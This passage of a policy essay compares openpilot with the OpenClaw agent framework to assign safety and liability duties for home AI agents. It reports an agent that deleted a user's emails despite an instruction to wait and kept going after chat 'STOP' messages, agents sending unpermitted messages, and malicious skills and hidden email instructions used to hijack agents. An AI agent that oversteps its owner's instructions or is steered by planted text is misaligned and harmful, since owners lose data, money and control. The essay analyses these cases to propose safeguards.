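Compulsory car insurance works much better in Europe because the minimum coverage is high. In Louisiana, where two passengers died in a car with a comma.ai device, the minimum for injuries is $15,000 per person and $30,000 per accident, which might not pay for even a few days in intensive care.

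Many owners may not have told their insurer about openpilot. Under EU law, an insurer generally can't refuse to pay injured people because the car broke technical safety rules. In Germany, the insurer can then usually recover at most €5,000 from an owner who increased the risk without reporting it. These rules protect victims well but give owners little reason to declare the device.

In the US, an insurer may be able to cancel a policy retroactively if the owner gave a false answer to an important question. States differ on whether an innocent victim still receives the minimum amount. The insurer has a weaker argument if it never asked about driver-assistance devices.

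Insurers could start by asking every customer whether the car has an added device that controls it, and which software the device runs. They could charge customers more for using forks with weaker driver monitoring. Setting the right price would be hard at first because nobody has reliable crash rates for openpilot or its forks.

Household insurance may be the only cover for drones and robot arms. Standard American homeowners' policies exclude aircraft but often make an exception for model or hobby aircraft that don't carry people or cargo. Some insurers remove this exception for drones, and paid flights usually fall under a separate exclusion for business activities. The policy will often pay if a robot arm burns a visitor, but normally not if the arm burns someone who lives in the home.

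Flying clubs offer a better model. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the largest such organisation in the US, has included up to $2.5 million of liability cover in its membership and expects members to follow its safety code. Unlike an insurance company, experienced members at a flying field can also see how somebody flies.

### When there is no insurer

Even compulsory insurance leaves some victims with nobody to claim against. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who can't pay from people nobody can find. Someone who anonymously publishes a modified version of an open component might be both. Making every such person buy insurance would be impractical, so the insurance should be attached to the car or drone.

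EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Some US states have similar funds, and many drivers carry insurance against being hit by an uninsured driver. These schemes usually don't help someone injured by a drone or a robot arm.

A separate fund for openpilot would probably be too small. A one-time charge of $50 on each of 30,000 devices would raise $1.5 million, less than a third of one $5 million claim. Spread over the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the US, the same claim would cost less than two cents per vehicle. A general fund for road accidents is therefore better, but it should be able to recover money from careless owners and from companies that sold defective products. Otherwise, ordinary drivers would pay for the risks that openpilot owners take.

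Countries could add a small charge to drone registration fees and use the money to compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified pilots. Home robot arms don't need a separate fund yet, because they are weak and serious injuries are probably rare. Owners can ask their household insurer whether their policy covers the arm before using it for dangerous tasks near visitors, such as handling boiling water.

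## Which of these lessons apply to open agent frameworks?

The engineering lessons from openpilot apply well to AI agents. Limits should be enforced outside the main software, defaults should be safe, and the operator should always be able to stop the system. The legal lessons apply less well, because much of the harm an agent can do is financial, while the rules on insurance, crash reports and product liability mainly cover physical harm.

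An agent framework is software that lets a language model act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Many people without engineering training now install one at home.

### How a non-expert builds an agent

The best-known open framework is OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had spent 13 years building a PDF software company (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). He started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (GitHub, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*).

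The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, now looks after the project and keeps it under the MIT licence, which openpilot also uses. Steinberger joined OpenAI in 2026 but still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors. In mid-2026 the foundation claimed that 4.5 million new agents, which it calls "claws", appeared every week. It is unclear how many were still in use a month later.

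Building an agent takes four steps:

1. Run the installer, confirm the wish to continue and select "QuickStart", as Codecademy explains in a beginners' tutorial.
2. Choose a language model, which either runs on a company's servers or on the owner's computer.
3. Connect a chat app for giving instructions, and the accounts and files the agent may use.
4. Add skills if needed. A skill is a folder with written instructions for the agent, sometimes with code.

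The agent can also do some of this work itself. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can install skills from a public collection or change its own code.

Most parts have a rough counterpart in a car with openpilot:

| Part of the agent | What it does | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Selects the next action | openpilot's driving network |
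| Framework | Connects the model to memory and tools | The rest of openpilot's main software |
| Tools and connectors | Give access to email, a browser or a command line | The wiring harness |
| Accounts, files and money | Are what the agent can change | The car's steering, throttle and brakes |
| Permissions and sandbox | Block some actions, if the owner sets them up | The panda's safety firmware |
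| Skills | Add instructions and code from other people | The changes in a fork, except that an owner can add dozens |

With both comma.ai and OpenClaw, the owner is the integrator and operator. But comma.ai supplies the driving network and the software around it, so it can test them together, whereas OpenClaw's developers can't test every model, tool and skill that an owner might combine.

The forum post *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)* reproduces a blunt warning that early OpenClaw users saw during setup. In it, the developers called OpenClaw a hobby project in beta and told people who weren't comfortable with basic security not to run it. They also asked users to confirm that they understood it was "inherently risky". The warning was honest, but it left beginners to judge a risk they probably didn't understand.

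### Agents that acted against their owners' wishes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent it several messages from her phone over about three minutes, including "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to her computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she could stop the agent only by killing all the processes there.

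Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her explanation. She had tried the same task on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

Yue set up and supervised the agent, while OpenClaw's developers built the framework. She could have given the agent access that didn't allow deletion. But the developers were better placed to prevent the fault, since an owner has little reason to expect a safety instruction to disappear halfway through a task. Yue is also an expert, so a beginner would be unlikely to have done better.

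OpenClaw's developers put much of the responsibility on the owner. Their *Security trust model* explains that in the default setup for a single trusted owner, the agent can run commands on the computer without asking for approval. It calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The developers also warn that the agent's model can be manipulated and advise owners to limit what it can reach.

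In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reviewed more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. They found 521 weaknesses in the 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete concerns. Access problems, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3 percent of the weaknesses.

One Reddit user had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight while the user slept, and used about two million tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers usually charge for. Both users had apparently set up their own agents. The researchers did not independently confirm such reports and don't know how many users had no trouble, so the study doesn't show how common these problems are.

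### Agents open to the internet

An owner controls OpenClaw through a program called the gateway. Strangers who can reach a badly configured gateway over the internet may be able to read private messages and steal the passwords and keys the agent uses. In March 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of such gateways with a quick search.

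*ASTELD* (2026) gives much larger, second-hand figures from reports in late March. According to those reports, more than 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet, more than 30,000 had material security risks, and attackers could directly exploit over 15,000 through known faults. The 30,000 figure is more useful than the 500,000 because an installation that is reachable but has a strong password isn't open to everyone.

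The owners configured these installations, and many agents run all day without anyone watching, but the project bears some of the responsibility. On an ordinary computer, the gateway by default accepts connections only from that computer. But the ready-made container images, which many people use on rented servers, make the gateway reachable from outside, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page. The developers call this exception deliberate and tell owners to require a login. A beginner who skips that advice makes a mistake that a safer default would have prevented.

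### Harmful add-ons

In early February 2026, security researchers disclosed a campaign to plant harmful skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill collection. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of these skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency data. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

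How common harmful skills are depends heavily on where and how researchers look:

- An early audit found 341 among 2,857 skills (12 percent), according to *SkillSieve* (2026). Almost all of them belonged to the same campaign.
- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers 98,380 skills from two other collections in January 2026. The researchers confirmed harmful behaviour in 157 (0.16 percent), as *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports.
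- *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the available safety checks labelled more than 30 percent of ClawHub's skills as suspicious or malicious.

The last figure is a poor estimate of how many skills are harmful, because the checks label a skill "suspicious" much more often than "malicious". The 12 percent figure dates from the middle of an attack. An owner cannot tell from any of these rates how likely the next download is to be harmful.

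Here the attackers are clearly the most to blame. The owner chose the skill, or let the agent choose it, but could rarely have recognised the danger. OpenClaw runs the collection and seems to have accepted some responsibility for it, since it partnered with the malware-checking service VirusTotal. This helped only partly. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 harmful skills in seven collections, 262 of them in three that already ran security checks, including ClawHub.

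### A separate layer that enforces limits

openpilot's panda blocks a steering command outside its limits even if the driving network requests it. OpenClaw's nearest equivalents are its permissions and sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and programs the agent can reach. The developers describe approval rules as "guardrails" and recommend sandboxing or a separate computer where the owner needs a strong barrier.

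Large companies don't rely on the default setup. OpenAI runs such agents with separate control services, sandboxes and automatic review. Nvidia's NemoClaw lets ordinary users install OpenClaw and a secure environment with one command.

For a home user, the most practical limits are often those set on the accounts the agent uses. One Reddit user recommended giving the agent its own GitHub key that only lets it propose changes to code. GitHub then blocks any other action the agent attempts. A prepaid card could limit how much an agent spends.

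The overnight loop shows why a spending cap is worth setting. It used two million tokens in six hours, which is eight million a day. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that gives:

8 million tokens × $10 per million × 30 days = $2,400 a month

The loop cost only about $20 in one night at this price, but it would have cost far more if the owner had been on holiday. A $50 cap would have stopped the agent on the first day.

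Like the panda, such limits can't check whether a permitted action is sensible. Permission to send email covers both a polite reply to a colleague and an insult to a customer. An owner can keep the agent from sending the insult by letting it only write drafts, but that also makes the agent less useful.

### Defaults and approval prompts

OpenClaw's network defaults are mostly cautious. Most chat channels answer a message from an unknown person with a pairing code instead of passing it to the agent. But the defaults also let agents that can send messages do so across chat services, and the default setup for a single owner lets agents run commands without asking.

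The developers have a practical reason not to add more restrictions. GitHub reports that users complained when OpenClaw tightened the limits on which files an agent could reach. Steinberger says it is hard to balance convenience with a safe enough default. comma.ai has the same problem with its driver monitoring.

There doesn't seem to be a good study of whether OpenClaw users read approval prompts. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. New users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Most requests were probably harmless, and experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so people weren't necessarily careless. Many experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising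 the agent more generally.

That may be reasonable for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code. It is much riskier for payments or messages, which often can't be taken back. OpenClaw should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly before actions that the owner can't undo. If it asks 50 times a day, people will probably approve a dangerous request along with the others.

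Software also has to enforce an approval rule from outside the conversation. Yue's agent didn't wait for approval because her rule was only text in the conversation, and compaction erased it. According to Akhond and colleagues, OpenClaw's developers responded to a complaint about poor visibility by adding a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval. The software enforces this requirement, so compaction can't erase it.

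### A brake that works outside the conversation

In a car with openpilot, the brake pedal works regardless of what the neural network does. Yue tried to stop her agent with ordinary chat messages, which relied on the agent's model to comply.

An agent's emergency stop should shut down the program and cut its access to accounts without involving the language model. It should also work from a phone, since the owner may be far from the computer. A related lesson from the security firm Trail of Bits' 2026 audit of OpenClaw was that the software needs to recheck permissions during long tasks so that withdrawing access takes effect immediately, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and the developers have fixed those that needed action.

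Even a perfect stop control would help less on an agent than brakes do in a car. A car can stop before it does any damage, but an agent may send 200 messages before its owner notices the first. Limiting the agent's speed would give the owner more time to stop it. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have held Yue's agent to about 30 in the three minutes she spent sending messages.

### Rules for modified copies and add-ons

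Anyone can change OpenClaw and share the result, just as with openpilot. The foundation could bar unsafe forks from using its name, but this would have the same limits as comma.ai's trademark. Skills matter more than forks, because an owner can change an agent's behaviour in seconds by adding a skill, without replacing the framework.

ClawHub has the power to refuse or remove skills, but it has far too many to inspect by hand. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. Of the June skills, 26,229 dated from March alone. If a person spent ten minutes on each of those, the work would take:

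26,229 × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 4,400 hours

That is about 27 people working full time for a month, not counting updates to older skills. The foundation named six engineers when it introduced its first staff.

Users don't do this work either. About 78 percent of the June skills had no stars and no comments. Among the skills whose text the researchers could analyse, 85 percent showed signs of using sensitive abilities, such as running commands or accessing the network. Many legitimate skills need these abilities, so using them doesn't show that a skill is harmful.

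Xiong and Zhang also tested ClawHub's three automatic scanners. Two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and marked those that deserved a closer look. After the results were weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills, the best scanner had caught 61 percent of the skills that deserved a closer look, and the worst had caught 22 percent. About 24 percent of the skills that no scanner flagged also deserved one. The pool was small and contained only skills whose exact files the researchers could match, so these rates may not apply to the whole collection. Still, an owner shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

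ClawHub could make attacks harder without reviewing every skill. If each new account could publish only five skills until someone had reviewed them, the twelve accounts in the February campaign could have published only 60 unreviewed skills instead of 1,184. The attackers might then have opened hundreds of accounts, so ClawHub would also need to verify publishers' identities. Some honest contributors would dislike that, especially those who want to remain anonymous.

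### Reports, registration and insurance

Home agents seem to have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reporting order, so the public record depends on what owners post and journalists notice. The OECD's incident monitor lists Yue's case as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), with an AI-generated summary. Her case is well known partly because of her job, and a beginner who lost the same emails might have told nobody.

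Reports of security vulnerabilities work better. Researchers and others filed 470 advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). This large number also reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these reports compulsory. But an agent that forgets an instruction usually hasn't been attacked, so its owner's resulting loss would not have to be reported.

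A good reporting rule would require companies that sell or host agents to report serious losses they learn about. It would let owners report voluntarily with one click, because making them report every deleted email would be excessive. The reports should name the model, the framework version and the skills in use, because otherwise nobody can tell which part failed.

Registering every home agent also seems impractical. Number plates work for cars because a car lasts, but someone can create an agent in minutes and delete it the same day. Identifying the agent where it acts makes more sense, because a bank or shop would then know that it is dealing with software and whom that software represents. The foundation has started a working group on agent identity, but people who want to hide can ignore a voluntary standard.

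Owners seem to have no general duty to insure a home agent. Household policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, so they may not pay if an agent leaks a friend's private messages or orders the wrong goods. Banks often refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but it is unsettled whether that includes payments made by an agent the customer gave access to. Owners can limit losses from such payments by giving the agent a card with little money on it.

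### Where the comparison fails

openpilot's task has fixed physical limits, so engineers can calculate how much steering an alert driver has time to correct. There is no such calculation for "manage my email". The worst outcome depends on what is in the inbox, who receives the messages and which other accounts someone could take over with them.

People also try to deceive agents on purpose. They rarely paint false lane lines to fool openpilot, but anyone can email an agent hidden instructions. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them makes data theft much harder, but an email assistant normally needs all three.

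The system also changes too fast for anyone to test it once and rely on the result. ClawHub grew by an average of about 350 skills a day between March and June. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill at one point let agents find and add other skills by themselves. An agent may therefore differ from the one its owner tested a few days earlier. In early 2026, attackers also used a compromised update of a programming tool called Cline to install OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, which nobody could do with openpilot on thousands of cars.

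Product liability law covers less of the harm from agents. The EU's new product liability directive covers lost private data but not purely financial loss. Someone might have a claim under the directive if a defective agent destroyed their family photos, but not if it bought €5,000 worth of the wrong shares. US courts also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. In both the EU and the US, a victim may still have a claim under a contract or for negligence.

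Finding a defendant is also harder. The OpenClaw Foundation is a non-profit that gives its software away, so it probably isn't strictly liable in the EU. The model provider sells a product, but it may argue that the framework lost the instruction or that the owner gave the agent too much access. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame each other.

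### Proposals for dividing the duties

In June 2025, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed dividing duties under the EU's AI Act along the supply chain. Model providers would build the basic safety tools, the companies that turn models into agents would adapt those tools to a particular use, and the organisations using the agents would follow the rules during operation. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework that takes a similar approach and also asks organisations to make specific people accountable for their agents.

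Both proposals assume that professionals build and run the agent. At home, the same beginner assembles and uses it, so a duty that appears divided in the proposals falls on one person.

Xiong and Zhang suggest separate layers of control, so that one failed check doesn't leave the owner unprotected. Information about the publisher helps users find skills, reviewers examine the contents, the owner's system limits what a skill can do, and records of its actions show what happened. But Xiong and Zhang have not tested the whole arrangement, and they don't say who should pay when every layer fails.

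A division for home agents could combine these ideas:

| Party | Main duty | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Make the model resist hidden instructions and publish how often it fails | It doesn't know which accounts the owner will connect |
| Framework developer | Enforce limits and a stop control outside the model, with safe defaults | Users may switch to a less restrictive copy |
| Skill collection | Verify publishers and check updates | This costs money and excludes some anonymous authors |
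| Skill author | State which files, accounts and commands the skill needs | Attackers will lie, so the framework must enforce the statement |
| Owner | Use separate accounts, set spending caps and supervise risky tasks | Beginners may not understand the risks |

The framework developer should do the most safety work before an agent runs, because one better default protects everyone who selects QuickStart. Demanding this of a volunteer working alone on a weekend project would be unfair. But OpenClaw now has paid staff, OpenAI's support and partnerships with more than 30 organisations, so its developers can do much more than warn beginners to be careful.
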